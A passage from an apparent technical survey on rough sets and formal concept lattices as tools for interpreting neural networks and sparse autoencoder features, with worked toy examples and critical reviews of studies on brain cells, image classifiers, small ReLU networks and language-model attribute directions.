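In the toy table, suppose two tokens are similar if they differ in at most one feature. Then t2 is similar to t1, and t1 to t6, but t2 and t6 differ in two features. The lower approximation of C shrinks to t2, t3 and t4, because t1 is similar to t6 and t5 is similar to t7. The upper approximation grows to all eight tokens, so the accuracy falls from 1 to 3/8. The drop is large because the table has only four features, so a difference of one matters a lot.

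With a tolerance relation, taking the upper approximation twice can give a larger set than taking it once, which never happens with equivalence classes. Here, the upper approximation of {t2} is {t1, t2, t3, t4}, and taking it again adds t6 and t8. Each repetition can add tokens that differ slightly from those already in the set, so the set can eventually include tokens that have little in common with t2.

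A natural way to measure the similarity of two tokens is to divide the number of sparse features active on both by the number active on at least one. Bolik and colleagues grouped 30,000 text snippets using a measure based on this overlap and often found coherent groups, such as texts about political conferences. But overlap was no better than the similarity of the original activations at recovering human categories. It also had around zero correlation with people's ratings of typicality, such as a robin being a more typical bird than a penguin. A boundary region built from overlap may therefore reflect which tokens the model represents similarly more than which cases people would consider borderline.

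### Allowing exceptions

With only a few features, classes are large, and a single exception can matter too much. If 164 of the 165 tokens in a class belong to C, the whole class is still in the boundary region. Wojciech Ziarko's variable-precision rough sets, published in 1993, allow a limited rate of error. They depend on the share of each class that lies in C, which Marwala and Crossingham call the rough membership:

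p(x) = |[x] ∩ C| / |[x]|

For a permitted error β below 0.5, a class is in the lower approximation if p is at least 1 − β, and in the upper approximation if p is greater than β.

Feature b alone divides the toy table into two classes. The tokens with b are t1, t2, t3, t4 and t6, and 80% of them are in C. The tokens without b are t5, t7 and t8, and a third of them are in C. Ordinary rough sets place all eight tokens in the boundary. With β = 0.3, the first class moves into the lower approximation and only the second stays in the boundary. The lower approximation now contains t6, which is not in C, so a token in it is no longer certain to be in C.

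Yiyu Yao developed decision-theoretic rough sets, which derive the threshold from the loss assigned to each decision. Suppose leaving a token undecided has a loss of 1 and wrongly accepting it has a loss of 4. If a fraction p of the tokens in a class should be accepted, accepting the whole class has an average loss of 4(1 − p) per token, which is less than 1 when p is above 75%. By the same calculation, a 70% threshold is right when the loss from a wrong acceptance is about 3.3 times the loss from leaving a token undecided.

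Relaxed inclusion uses the same kind of share. *Rough Concept Analysis* (Kent, 2018) explicitly matches the rough-set measure of a rule with the strength of a partial implication in formal concept analysis. Both measure what share of the objects that satisfy the condition also satisfy the conclusion.

With variable-precision rough sets, we compare each class once with a fixed category, and the classes don't overlap. Relaxed inclusion instead applies between features, so one feature can lie inside a second, which lies inside a third.

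### Why 70% inclusion is not an order

Suppose feature X is active on 10 tokens and feature Y on 100. Y shares seven tokens with X and 70 with a third feature, Z. At a threshold of 70%, X counts as inside Y, and Y counts as inside Z. But the seven tokens that X shares with Y can all be among the 30 that Y does not share with Z. If X's other three tokens are also outside Z, X and Z share no tokens.

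More generally, if two successive inclusions hold at a threshold r, then

|X ∩ Z| ≥ r|X| − (1 − r)|Y|

At a 70% threshold, this guarantees an overlap only if Y has fewer than 7/3 times as many tokens as X. At a stricter threshold of 99%, at least 89% of X lies inside Z even if Y has ten times as many tokens as X.

Allowing approximate inclusion can break two other rules. In a partial order, two different items can't each be below the other, but two features that are each active on ten tokens and share eight of them are each 80% inside the other. The overlap of two features may also fail to be their meet, which must contain everything that is inside both. If X is 70% inside Y and 70% inside Z, as little as 40% of X may be inside their overlap, so X may not count as inside it.

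A diagram drawn with relaxed inclusion therefore lacks the guarantees of a concept lattice. A path from X up through Y to Z does not show that X is a special case of Z. Adding links to make the relation transitive would put X below Z even when they share no tokens. It is safer to read each link on its own, with its percentage, and to check longer paths directly against the tokens. These restrictions apply to Zhang and colleagues' order of Gemma features, which uses the 70% rule.

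### Combining rough sets with concept lattices

Rough concept analysis keeps the guarantees of a lattice because it changes the table but still requires exact inclusion. Kent starts with a table of objects and attributes (a formal context) whose objects are divided into classes, then builds two new tables. The upper table gives an object an attribute if any member of its class has it, and the lower table does so only if every member has it. Each new table has an ordinary concept lattice, and every concept of the original table has an approximation in both.

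Kent's example has eight organisms, nine attributes and 19 formal concepts. Two of the attributes, living in water and needing chlorophyll, divide the organisms into four classes: leech, bream and frog; dog; spike-weed and reed; and bean and maize. The upper approximation of the table has nine concepts and the lower approximation has ten. In the original table, the concept of limbed animals contains bream, frog and dog. Its upper approximation adds the leech, which shares a class with the bream and frog. Its lower approximation keeps only the dog.

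The approximations lose some distinctions. For example, "limbed animals" and "limbed animals that live on land" have the same upper and lower approximations, so Kent calls them roughly equal. The upper table can also include combinations that don't exist. Beans germinate with two leaves and maize with one, but because they share a class, the upper table marks each as possibly germinating with one leaf and with two, although no organism in the original table does both. Kent discusses a stricter definition that would avoid this but chooses the looser one, partly because it is easier to handle mathematically.

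For a language model, each class could be a word, and its objects could be the word's occurrences in different contexts. The upper table would show features active on a word in at least one context, and the lower table those active in every context. Comparing the tables could separate stable features from those Bolik and colleagues saw switching off. The upper table might also restore crosses that absorption removes in some contexts, but not those it removes in every context.

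Two other kinds of lattice change how features combine. Ivo Düntsch and Günther Gediga introduced property-oriented concept lattices in 2002, and Yao introduced object-oriented ones in 2004. Both use a pair of operators borrowed from modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. For a set of features B and a set of tokens A,

B^◇ = the tokens with at least one feature in B

B^□ = the tokens whose features are all in B

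A^◇ = the features active on at least one token in A

A^□ = the features active only on tokens in A

An object-oriented concept is a pair (A, B) with A = B^◇ and B = A^□. Its extent A is a union of features' token sets, so it can express "or". In the toy table, the tokens with b or c are t1 to t6, and the tokens with c are t2 to t5. These two sets happen to be the upper and lower approximations of C from features a, b and c. A property-oriented concept has A = B^□ and B = A^◇. Its extent is the set of tokens on which certain features are all absent. For example, t1 and t8 are the tokens with neither c nor d.

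Object-oriented concepts could help with feature splitting and absorption. The union of "algebra" and "geometry" can recover "math", and the union of "starts with s" and "short" includes the word that the first feature misses. But unions can also join unrelated features, and there are just as many combinations to consider.

Three-way concept analysis, which Jianjun Qi, Ling Wei and Yao proposed in 2014, lists the features active on every token in a group and those active on none, and leaves the rest undecided. For example, tokens t1 to t4 all have features a and b, all lack d, and differ on c, so c is undecided. The method is equivalent to giving every feature a second column for its absence, so it has the same drawback for sparse dictionaries.

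The method can also start with a group of features. Tokens t2 to t4 have both b and c, t7 and t8 have neither, and t1, t5 and t6 have only one. For a family of related features, the same approach would separate the clear cases from the partial ones without listing thousands of absent features.

Howlader and Banerjee handle negation by relaxing the definition of a formal concept. The tokens without d are t1 to t4 and t8. They are not an extent, because the only feature they share is a, which is active on all eight tokens. A semiconcept needs to satisfy only one of the two conditions A′ = B and B′ = A, so this group paired with {a} qualifies. Howlader and Banerjee also define lower and upper approximations for semiconcepts, but semiconcepts do not generally form a lattice.

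The two theories can also work one after the other. Tripathy and colleagues first used rough sets to find rules for diagnosing fever, then arranged the rules in a concept lattice to see which symptoms they shared. All seven rules in their example were correct for the ten patients, but each applied to only one or two of them.

### Rough sets in neural networks

Researchers have used rough sets with neural networks for many years, mostly to design networks or to produce rules alongside them. A rough neuron is a pair of ordinary neurons, one for a lower bound and one for an upper bound. *A Survey on Uncertainty Reasoning and Quantification for Decision Making* (2022) lists separate weights and biases for the two neurons, and a coefficient for each output. *Condition Monitoring of Transformer Bushings Using Computational Intelligence* (2022) applied rough neurons to the insulated fittings of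 electrical transformers. It simulated the upper and lower neurons separately and added their outputs.

*Rough extreme learning machine* (2017) makes more direct use of the approximations. It divides the training data into a lower and an upper approximation set and fits separate output weights for each. The prediction is a weighted average,

T = c · T_lower + (1 − c) · T_upper

These designs build uncertainty into the network's architecture. They don't describe what the units of an ordinary network have learned.

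Marwala and Crossingham wanted a model that was as accurate as a neural network but also gave readable rules. They used the six demographic attributes from a 2001 survey at South African antenatal clinics to estimate whether a woman had HIV. They replaced the weights in the network's output layer with the outputs of rough-set rules, then sampled 500 versions of the combined model, which used between 50 and 550 rules and 88 on average. The model was correct in 62% of cases, the same as an ordinary network, compared with 58% for rough sets alone. The area under its ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking, was only 0.59. The rules relate demographic attributes to HIV status, so they don't explain what the network's hidden units represent.

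Guo and Li combined rough sets with abductive learning, in which a classifier proposes labels and a logical knowledge base corrects them. Rough sets remove unnecessary conditions from the rules in the knowledge base, correct or delete rules with too many exceptions, and generate new rules, including negative ones such as "an animal that walks upright is not a tiger". The classifier then trains on the corrected labels, and the cycle repeats.

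They tested the method on photographs of ten kinds of animals with eleven attributes, such as "furry" and "hunter". The scores are the share of images for which the method's first choice was correct:

| Images with labels | Rough-set method | MixMatch | FixMatch | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.685 | 0.305 | 0.132 | – |
| 50% | 0.708 | 0.340 | 0.173 | – |
| 100% | 0.768 | – | – | 0.765 |

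MixMatch and FixMatch are standard methods for learning from partly labelled data. FixMatch scored barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten animals, which suggests it was a weak baseline here and makes the large gaps less impressive. With all labels available, the rules made almost no difference.

The gains were also small on a second task, predicting prison sentences for theft from partly labelled cases. Starting without rules, the method had a mean error of 0.875, compared with 0.894 for linear regression. With a complete knowledge base, its mean error was 0.824, compared with 0.825 for an earlier abductive method without rough sets.

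People chose and named the attributes in Guo and Li's animal experiment. Replacing them with learned features would test whether rough sets can find short, accurate rules in a dictionary that nobody has labelled. No published study appears to have applied rough sets to sparse autoencoder features.

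## Lattices built from brain recordings and classifier networks

Researchers have built concept lattices from recordings of brain cells, from the neurons of image classifiers and from a network with five hidden neurons. Others have trained networks to follow a lattice. Most of the data tables used in this work are far smaller than those of sparse autoencoder features, which makes it easier to see what a lattice adds and how to test it.

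### Brain cells that respond to faces

In *Interpreting the Neural Code with Formal Concept Analysis*, Endres and Földiák (2008) used pictures as the objects and brain cells as the attributes. The cells came from STSa, a visual area in the temporal lobe where some cells respond to faces. Electrodes recorded 26 cells while a macaque looked at pictures of heads, bodies, animals, fruit, scenes and drawings. Each picture appeared for 55 milliseconds, with no gap before the next.

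A brain cell responds with electrical spikes, so the cutoff must specify a time window and a number of spikes. Endres and Földiák averaged over possible windows and spike counts, giving more weight to those that best predicted which picture the monkey had seen, and entered a cross when the probability of a strong response was above 0.5. They left out cells whose responses carried no clear information about the pictures. Since no cell had been tested on all 1,704 pictures, they also used formal concept analysis to find groups of cells tested on the same ones. This gave them two tables, one with 364 pictures and 13 cells and one with 600 pictures and 12 cells.

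One part of the first lattice contained only faces. Its upper concepts, with three cells each, introduced human and cartoon faces. The lower ones, with up to seven cells, mostly introduced single monkey faces. Endres and Földiák suggest that a monkey's brain represents other monkeys in more detail than humans or cartoons. In the second lattice, some concepts contained faces and others contained mostly "roundish" things. A concept below both kinds contained pictures with both properties. In a tree, it could have had only one parent.

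To check these results, the researchers assigned the pictures to the responses at random. A naive observer could then no longer find labels such as "face" or "round" for the concepts. This supports the labels but not the structure, because reassigning the pictures only renames the rows and leaves the lattice's shape unchanged. Testing the structure would have required shuffling each neuron's column separately. Raising the probability cutoff from 0.5 to 0.7 preserved the face and "roundish" structures, although some pictures moved to higher concepts.

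Endres and Földiák also built random tables with ten pictures and ten cells. When each picture activated one cell, the concepts lay side by side between the top and the bottom of the lattice. When each picture activated five, the lattice was much taller, and many of its concepts introduced neither a picture nor a cell. The share of active units strongly affects a lattice's shape, even when the units represent nothing.

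Endres, Adam and colleagues (2012), in *Explicit coding in the brain*, applied the method to brain scans of one person looking at 72 pictures. A classifier learned yes-or-no features that linked the scans to the pictures, and the table recorded which features went with each picture. For a high-level visual area, the lattice separated animate from inanimate things and grouped plants with the inanimate. With more features, plants became a separate group. The features also correlated strongly with the person's ratings of how similar and familiar the objects were. These ratings provide an independent check that the monkey study lacked, though only for one person.

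### Conceptual views of image classifiers

In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron on the same input without noise. *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks* (Hirth and Hanika, 2022, revised 2026) does this for the last hidden layer of image classifiers. Its many-valued view consists of two tables with one column per neuron. The object view has a row O for each image, containing the neurons' activations. The class view has a row W for each class, containing the weights connecting the neurons to that class's output.

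To test this view, they assigned each image to the class with the nearest row and measured how often the network chose the same class, a rate they call fidelity. On 100,000 test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, fidelity was at least 93.5% for 22 of 24 networks. The lowest value was 57.5%, for the compact network MobileNetV1.

High fidelity is less surprising than it looks. The squared distance between an image and a class is

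‖O − W‖² = ‖O‖² + ‖W‖² − 2 O·W

The first term is the same for every class, and O·W is the network's score for the class, apart from a constant. The nearest class can therefore differ from the network's choice only because of that constant or because the class rows have different lengths. So the test mainly confirms that the two tables contain the network's final step.

Hirth and Hanika also used these tables to compare networks by the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, which matches the points of two networks so that the distances between points in one agree as closely as possible with those in the other. It does not depend on the order of the neurons and works for layers of different sizes. Similar architectures often formed visible clusters, which were finer in the class view than in the object view. This comparison uses the numerical tables, so it isn't evidence for the lattices.

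The symbolic view replaces each neuron's value with a cross in one of two columns, one for values above a threshold and the other for values at or below it. Hirth and Hanika tried means, medians and other thresholds, but zero worked best. They then repeated the nearest-class test with the crosses. For 12 of the 16 ImageNet networks with ReLU neurons, fidelity fell below 4%, and the highest among the 16 was 57%. The other eight networks use Swish, a smooth function similar to ReLU that can output small negative values. Their fidelity was 76–96%.

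Every class still had its own pattern of crosses in all 24 networks. But this is weak evidence that the crosses preserve the information that matters, because ten yes-or-no columns are enough to give each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes a different pattern, and each of these networks has at least 1,024 neurons.

Hirth and Hanika attribute the ReLU failures to the lack of negative values, which makes the "at or below zero" columns less meaningful. They then trained small networks on Fruits-360, a set of photographs of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables, using different activation functions and between 16 and 512 neurons in the last hidden layer:

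| Activation function | Fidelity with numbers | Fidelity with crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 98.3–99.8% | 94.3–97.8% |
| ReLU | 99.7–99.9% | 79.9–90.0% |
| Swish | 99.5–99.9% | 77.1–89.6% |
| Linear | 99.9% | 55.5–81.5% |

Tanh outputs range from −1 to 1, and a cut at zero divided them almost equally. The ReLU networks did much better here than on ImageNet, and zero also divided their activations roughly in half. This suggests that a cut at zero can work for ReLU neurons if they are often inactive. Sparse autoencoder features are inactive on most inputs, so they may not fail as the ImageNet networks did.

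Hirth and Hanika trained five Tanh networks with 16 neurons in the last hidden layer. A decision tree classified 1–2% of the fruit images correctly from the numerical view but 86–98% from the crosses, which thus allowed a simple, readable model to imitate the network.

The lattices were less readable. They had roughly 130,000 concepts with both columns for each neuron, and between 5,200 and 6,573 with only the "above zero" columns. We can infer almost nothing from these sizes about what the networks learned, because filling a table of 131 classes and 16 neurons by coin tosses would give about 6,400 concepts on average, by the formula for random tables used earlier. Hirth and Hanika nevertheless treat the size of the lattice as an upper limit on the number of concepts a network has learned.

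The contents of the lattices are more informative. One network had identical crosses for a type of cherry and for plums, and another did for two kinds of red apple. In a table filled in by coin tosses, any two classes would share a pattern only about one time in eight, and the matching classes would rarely be such similar fruits. A third network clearly separated cherries from plums, so the networks had not all learned the same distinctions.

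Finally, Hirth and Hanika related the neurons to properties such as colour, shape and botanical family. Under one of their rules, a fruit is orange if neurons 9, 13 and 14 are all at or below zero. The rule's confidence is about 0.54, so it is wrong almost half the time. Such rules also require a list of human-defined properties, and the neurons may respond to something that isn't on it.

### Logic trees from a small ReLU network

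Rules derived from a network's own arithmetic can describe the network exactly. *Triadic Concept Analysis for Logic Interpretation of Simple Artificial Networks* (Schmitt, 2026) derives such rules for networks with one output and one layer of ReLU neurons. Each attribute has a value x between 0 and 1, and the network must receive one input number for every combination of present and absent attributes. To get that number, multiply together x for each present attribute and 1 − x for each absent one.

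Suppose an object has the values 0.8 for attribute p and 0.1 for attribute q. The network then receives the four numbers in the first row:

| | Neither | Only q | Only p | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Weight | −8 | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Rounded weight | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Bit worth 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bit worth 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The method has four steps:

1. Divide the inputs into regions according to which ReLU neurons are active. Within a region the network is linear, so a single weight for each combination describes it completely. In the example, the score is 0.18 × (−8) + 0.02 × 3 + 0.72 × 6 + 0.08 × 2 = 3.1.
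2. Rescale the weights and round them down to whole numbers, then write these in binary. The result is a three-dimensional table of regions, combinations and bits.
3. Find triadic concepts. These are blocks of regions, combinations and bits that contain only ones and can't be enlarged in any of the three directions. Choose the block with the largest total value, delete its ones from the table, and repeat until none are left.
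4. Turn the combinations in each block into a small decision tree.

In the example, the first block contains "only q" and "only p" with both bits, so it means "exactly one of p and q" and has a weight of 3. The second block means "both p and q" and has a weight of 2. The new score is 3 × (0.02 + 0.72) + 2 × 0.08 = 2.38. Schmitt also rescales the decision threshold from 2 to 2.36, so the object stays in the same class. The trees reproduce the network's score except for rounding, and more bits reduce the rounding error.

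Schmitt tested the method on data about whether people donate blood, using four attributes: the time since the last donation, the number of donations, the total amount donated and the time since the first donation. The network had 16 inputs and five ReLU neurons, and it classified 178 donors and 178 non-donors with 74% accuracy. With seven bits, the blocks had the same accuracy. Four blocks covered the five most important regions, which contained 305 of the 356 people, and each block was at least 70% accurate on the people it covered.

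One of these blocks is easy to read. It describes people who donated recently, have donated often and in large amounts, and started not long ago. Everyone it picked out was a donor, but it found only 9% of the donors. Schmitt calls the trees of two other blocks hard to interpret and examines their branches one by one, so an exact description of a network can still be difficult to understand. Ranking the blocks by total value and by accuracy gave different lists, so the choice of blocks depends on the ranking method.

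The main limit is the number of inputs, which doubles with every attribute. Ten attributes need 1,024 inputs, and 30 need more than a billion. The number of regions can also double with each ReLU neuron, but Schmitt needs to store weights only for the regions where a single neuron is active and can add these to get the others. The method also requires a network trained on such inputs from the start, so it can't be applied to an existing language model.

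### Networks built from lattices

In *On Neural Network Architecture based on Concept Lattices*, Kuznetsov, Makhazhanov and Ushakov (2017) also used lattices to design networks, to avoid guessing how many neurons a network needs. They turned the training data into a yes-or-no table, computed its concepts, and selected those that best predicted the class. Each selected concept became a neuron in the last hidden layer, and the direct links between concepts in the upper part of the lattice determined the network's connections. They then set the weights by ordinary training.

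On five public datasets, this network had a higher F-score than a standard neural network on three and a lower one on two. Some test sets were small, with only 31 patients for heart disease. In *Training Neural Networks Based on Formal Concepts*, Kuznetsov and Zueva (2024) first grouped related attributes into clusters and then used ten object-oriented concepts, whose extents are unions, as neurons. The method scored 0.79–0.84 on loan applications, where none of the standard methods exceeded 0.74, but the best standard methods did better on wine quality and mammography.

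These networks are small, and in 2021 Kwuida and Ignatov still described the use of formal concept analysis for deep learning as an open question. *Formal Concept Lattices are Good Semantic Scaffolds for Concept-Based Learning* (Vemuri, Adhikari and colleagues, 2026) applies lattices to larger image classifiers. It uses concept bottleneck models, which first predict named attributes, such as "long beak", and then use them to predict the class. Most such models learn all attributes at one layer, but Vemuri and colleagues used a lattice to decide how deep in the network to teach each attribute.

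The objects in their tables are classes and the attributes are named properties, so the tables contain no network activations. Experts supplied 85 attributes for AwA2, a dataset of 50 kinds of animals. For ImageNet100 and CIFAR100, which have 100 classes each, the researchers kept 700 attributes suggested by a language model. The AwA2 table is by far the smallest, but its lattice has 64,315 concepts, compared with 1,593 and 915 for the other two. About 37% of the cells in the AwA2 table have crosses, compared with less than 3% in the others. Building the largest lattice took 37 seconds.

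To match lattice levels to the network's blocks, Vemuri and colleagues grouped each block's activations into as many clusters as there were classes. They counted the classes in each cluster and looked for a lattice level whose extents contained a similar number of classes on average. Blocks that still mix many classes are therefore matched to more general concepts than later blocks. At each chosen block, the network learns to predict both the attributes from the matched level and the group of classes that share a concept with the correct class. Each block's class scores depend on those of the previous chosen block, so a class ruled out early is rarely predicted later.

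The main experiments used two levels of each lattice and compared the method with ten other concept-based models. Impurity measures how mixed the classes are within clusters of activations, averaged over the blocks, and lower is better:

| | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the lattice | 91.9% | 92.1% | 79.5% |
| Best accuracy among the ten | 88.3% | 93.1% | 79.1% |
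| Impurity with the lattice | 0.573 | 0.571 | 0.622 |
| Best impurity among the ten | 0.659 | 0.615 | 0.705 |

The accuracy gain was clear only on ImageNet100. On CIFAR100, a simpler version with all the attribute layers at the end of the network reached 82.4%, so spreading them across the network lowered accuracy. The lower impurity is partly a direct result of training, because only this method trains earlier blocks to group classes. Giving the class groups more weight reduced impurity on ImageNet100 from 0.573 to 0.549 but cut accuracy from 91.9% to 85.2%.

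Vemuri and colleagues also tested whether the hierarchy had to come from a lattice. When they used two levels of attributes written by GPT-4 instead, accuracy on the three datasets was 91.5%, 92.7% and 80.4%, about the same as with the lattice. In another test, they replaced the correct class group with a wrong one half the time, and accuracy on ImageNet100 fell from 91.4% to 29.0%. This test is less informative, because wrong labels would be harmful in any hierarchy.

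The two versions differed more when the researchers switched off 1% of the attributes. On ImageNet100, accuracy fell to 60.6% with the lattice but only to 89.2% with GPT-4's hierarchy. Vemuri and colleagues take the small drop as a sign of concept leakage, where the model passes on class information that the attributes don't express. The large drop could also mean the lattice version is fragile. Switching off attributes that are irrelevant to an image would help separate these explanations, because a model that uses attributes as labelled should lose little accuracy.

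People can also correct the network's mistakes at different depths. If it confuses a dog with an elephant, a general attribute is probably wrong, while confusing a dog with a cat suggests an error in a more specific one. On ImageNet100, changing attributes at the block where the correct class had dropped out fixed more errors than changing them only at the last attribute layer.

### Reading a lattice out or building it in

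A lattice derived from a trained network can reveal distinctions that nobody specified, such as the one between cherries and plums, which one classifier merged and another kept apart. It shows which units are active on the same inputs, but not whether later layers use that combination. To test this, a researcher could switch off the units in a concept's intent and check whether the network's behaviour changes only on the inputs in its extent. This test is less necessary for Schmitt's trees because they reproduce the network's output exactly. No such exact translation is available for language-model directions or sparse autoencoder features.

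Training a network to follow a given lattice can show whether the network is able to learn that order, how much accuracy it loses by doing so, and whether the order helps people correct mistakes. It can't show how networks organize concepts on their own. The lattices that Vemuri and colleagues used did not depend on training a network. In their plots, ordinary concept bottleneck models mostly separated the classes only in the last block, while the lattice-trained network separated them gradually, so the gradual order came from the extra training.

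Even a neuron built to represent a concept may not represent it after training. In the networks of Kuznetsov and colleagues, the lattice fixes a neuron's connections, but training sets their weights. A neuron connected to "smooth" and "not firm" could end up responding to only one of them. Its label would then describe only the design, so someone would have to check its activations to learn what it detects.

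Networks with a built-in lattice could also help test methods for extracting a lattice from a network. A researcher could train a network on a known lattice, confirm that it had learned the attributes, and then build a new lattice from its activations without using the attributes' names. Comparing the two lattices would show how much of the original order the method recovers and how many false relations it adds. Researchers can't make this comparison for an ordinary language model, because nobody knows the correct lattice.

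## Lattices built from attribute directions in language models

Two studies use formal concept analysis to compare language models with tables of known facts, such as which animals can fly. One uses the words a model predicts to determine which objects have which attributes, and the other uses directions in a model's embeddings.

### A table from fill-in-the-blank sentences

A masked language model, such as BERT, learns to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. In *From Tokens to Lattices*, Xiong and Staab (2025) used these predictions to build formal contexts from trained models. One of their patterns for animals is "The … is an animal that can …". They fill in a behaviour, such as "fly", and record the probability the model gives to each animal's name in the other blank, which produces a whole column of the table at once. They fill other tables row by row, for example by giving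 the model a country's name and having it predict the official language.

Xiong and Staab used three patterns for each table and took either the average or the highest of the three probabilities. Most of these are tiny, so they rescaled the logarithms and entered a cross when

(log p − log p_min) / (log p_max − log p_min) > α

where p_min and p_max are the lowest and highest probabilities in the whole table. Suppose these are 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻¹. A pair with a probability of 10⁻³ then scores 0.67, and a pair with 10⁻⁴ scores 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.6, which worked best in their tests, only the first pair gets a cross. Since the two extremes come from the whole table, adding one unusual animal can change the crosses of all the others.

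The tests used three tables: 165 regions with 45 official languages, 354 animals with 25 behaviours, and 122 diseases with 33 symptoms. The baseline measured how close the embeddings of the two names were, such as those of a region and a language. For languages, BERT ranked a correct answer first in 72–75% of cases, compared with 25% for the baseline. For animals, BERT ranked a correct answer first in only 8% of cases and in the top ten in 49%. If the ranking covered only the 25 behaviours, random guessing would place a correct answer in the top ten at least 40% of the time. For diseases, a model trained on biomedical texts did better than ordinary BERT, and common diseases were easier than rare ones.

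A second test measured how well the method predicted whether each object belonged to a given formal concept. With the highest of the three probabilities, the F1 score for languages was about 0.7, against 0.2 for the baseline. For animals it was 0.62–0.64, against 0.27–0.40, but with the biomedical model the baseline reached 0.63. Mean average precision, which measures how well a method ranks the answers without a cutoff, was 0.39–0.42 for the three BERT models and 0.38–0.40 for the baseline. The evidence is therefore good for official languages but weak for animal behaviour.

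The lattice for languages includes a concept of regions where people speak both German and French, such as Switzerland, Luxembourg and Belgium. Xiong and Staab call such concepts latent because people have no common name for them. Any table with correct columns for German and French would produce this concept, so the model's role is to supply the crosses that mark which languages are spoken in each region.

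To explain where the crosses come from, Xiong and Staab assume that every sentence in the training text states a true pair from a hidden table. They argue that a program could then recover the table by counting which objects and attributes occur together. But real text also contains sentences like "penguins cannot fly", which puts "penguins" and "fly" together although the pair is false. The argument also applies to a program without a neural network, so it explains more about why text contains such a table than about how a model stores it.

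### From directions to regions

Models like GPT predict only the next word, so the blank would have to come at the end of the sentence. To test the lattice representation hypothesis, Xiong instead looks for each attribute as a direction in the model's embeddings. The hypothesis is that these directions, each with a threshold, organize the model's concepts into a lattice.

Each object g has an embedding v, and each attribute m has a direction d. To find the direction for "can fly", Xiong takes the embeddings of animals that can fly and of those that can't, and computes

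d = (Σ₊ + Σ₋ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average embeddings of the two groups, so their difference points from the animals that can't fly towards those that can. The matrices Σ₊ and Σ₋ describe how the embeddings vary within each group. Multiplying by the inverse gives less weight to dimensions where animals in the same group differ widely, and the small constant λ keeps the calculation stable. The threshold τ is halfway between the two groups' average positions along d.

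Few attributes separate perfectly, so Xiong defines a soft incidence, the probability that an object has an attribute:

P = σ(α(v · d − τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

An object exactly on the boundary gets 0.5, and α controls how sharply the probability changes. If v · d is 0.5 above the threshold, P is 0.73 for α = 2 and 0.99 for α = 10. An object gets a cross when P is at least a chosen confidence level δ, which is the same as requiring

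v · d ≥ τ + ln(δ/(1 − δ))/α

The soft incidence therefore only moves the flat boundary before the table becomes yes-or-no. A higher δ removes crosses, which Xiong expects to make the lattice coarser in most cases, but it can also make the lattice finer. For example, a table with three objects, three attributes and a cross in every cell has one concept, and removing one cross from each row and column gives it eight.

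The next step is to remove the thresholds by moving the origin. Suppose two attributes in a plane require x ≥ 2 and y ≥ 3. If we subtract (2, 3) from every embedding, the conditions become x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0. In general, we need a point c that lies on every boundary, meaning c · d = τ for each attribute with direction d and threshold τ. If a third attribute required x + y ≥ 4, no such point would exist, because the first two boundaries meet only at (2, 3), which is not on the third.

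Such a point always exists if the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others. Independence is plausible for the 60 to 184 attributes in each of Xiong's datasets, since the embeddings have thousands of dimensions. A sparse autoencoder's directions can't all be independent if it has more features than the activations have dimensions, so the thresholds would usually still be needed.

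After the shift, a concept with the attributes Y is the region

R(Y) = {v : v · d ≥ 0 for the direction d of every attribute in Y}

Each attribute defines a half-space, and a concept's region is the overlap of its attributes' half-spaces. If "bird" has only the attribute "can fly" and "predator" only "can hunt", birds of prey lie in the overlap of the two half-spaces. ReLU features form regions in the same way, but their directions come from training an autoencoder rather than from labels.

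The theorem that these concepts form a complete lattice holds for any directions, even random ones, so only the experiments can support the hypothesis. In the proof, Xiong calls everything after the construction of the table a "standard FCA result".

### Problems with the soft scores

The experiments on order don't use the yes-or-no table. Xiong gives each concept a profile π, a list of its average projections onto all attribute directions, and scales the profile to length one. The score for "A is included in B" is

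Inclusion(A, B) = Σ φ(π_B(m)) σ(π_A(m)) / Σ φ(π_B(m)), where φ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ)

Both sums run over all attributes m. The score is a weighted average of how strongly A has each attribute, with more weight on the attributes that are strong in B. If B is "bird" and A is "eagle", the score should be high because eagles have the typical attributes of birds.

In a partial order, every concept is fully included in itself. Here, a concept with the profile (0.6, 0.8) is included in itself only to degree 0.67. Profiles have length 1, so no entry can exceed 1 and no score can exceed σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

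With more attributes, the entries shrink and the scores move closer together. The animal dataset has 100 attributes, so a typical entry is about 0.1 in size, and every possible score lies between roughly 0.47 and 0.53. The weights also favour B's own attributes only slightly, since an entry of 0 has a weight of 0.69 and an entry of 1 has a weight of 1.31. If B had one attribute at 1 and the other 99 at 0, the attribute at 1 would get about 2% of the total weight.

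For such small entries, we can approximate σ and φ by straight lines. If S_A and S_B are the sums of the two profiles and n is the number of attributes, this gives

Inclusion(A, B) ≈ ½ + (0.69 S_A + 0.5 π_A · π_B) / (4(0.69 n + 0.5 S_B))

The product π_A · π_B measures how similar the two profiles are and is the same in both directions. With 100 attributes, the score for A in B is therefore higher than the score for B in A exactly when A's profile has the larger sum. This is reasonable for related concepts, because more specific concepts have more attributes. But the sum for A, S_A, doesn't depend on B, and it can easily outweigh the similarity. If S_A is 5 and the similarity is 0.3, the score for A in B is 0.513. If the concepts had nothing in common and the similarity were 0, the score would still be 0.512.

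Xiong also defines the profile of a meet as the minimum of the two profiles for each attribute, and the profile of a join as the maximum, but the meet of "bird" and "predator" should have the attributes of both. If the profiles list "can fly" and "can hunt", "bird" is (1, 0) and "predator" is (0, 1). The formulas give their meet the profile (0, 0), which describes something that neither flies nor hunts, and give (1, 1), the profile of a bird of prey, to their join.

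The minimum would be right for the degrees to which objects belong to two concepts, since an object in the meet must belong to both. But profiles describe attributes, and the meet combines the attributes of both concepts instead of keeping only the shared ones. The version published at ICLR 2026 keeps this formula, although it defines the meet correctly.

### The WordNet experiments

Xiong tested the hypothesis on five datasets from WordNet, a database that sorts English nouns into categories and subcategories. The datasets cover animals, plants, foods, events and cognition, and contain between 1,009 and 7,704 objects each. GPT-4o proposed the attributes, such as "lays eggs", and labeled which objects had them.

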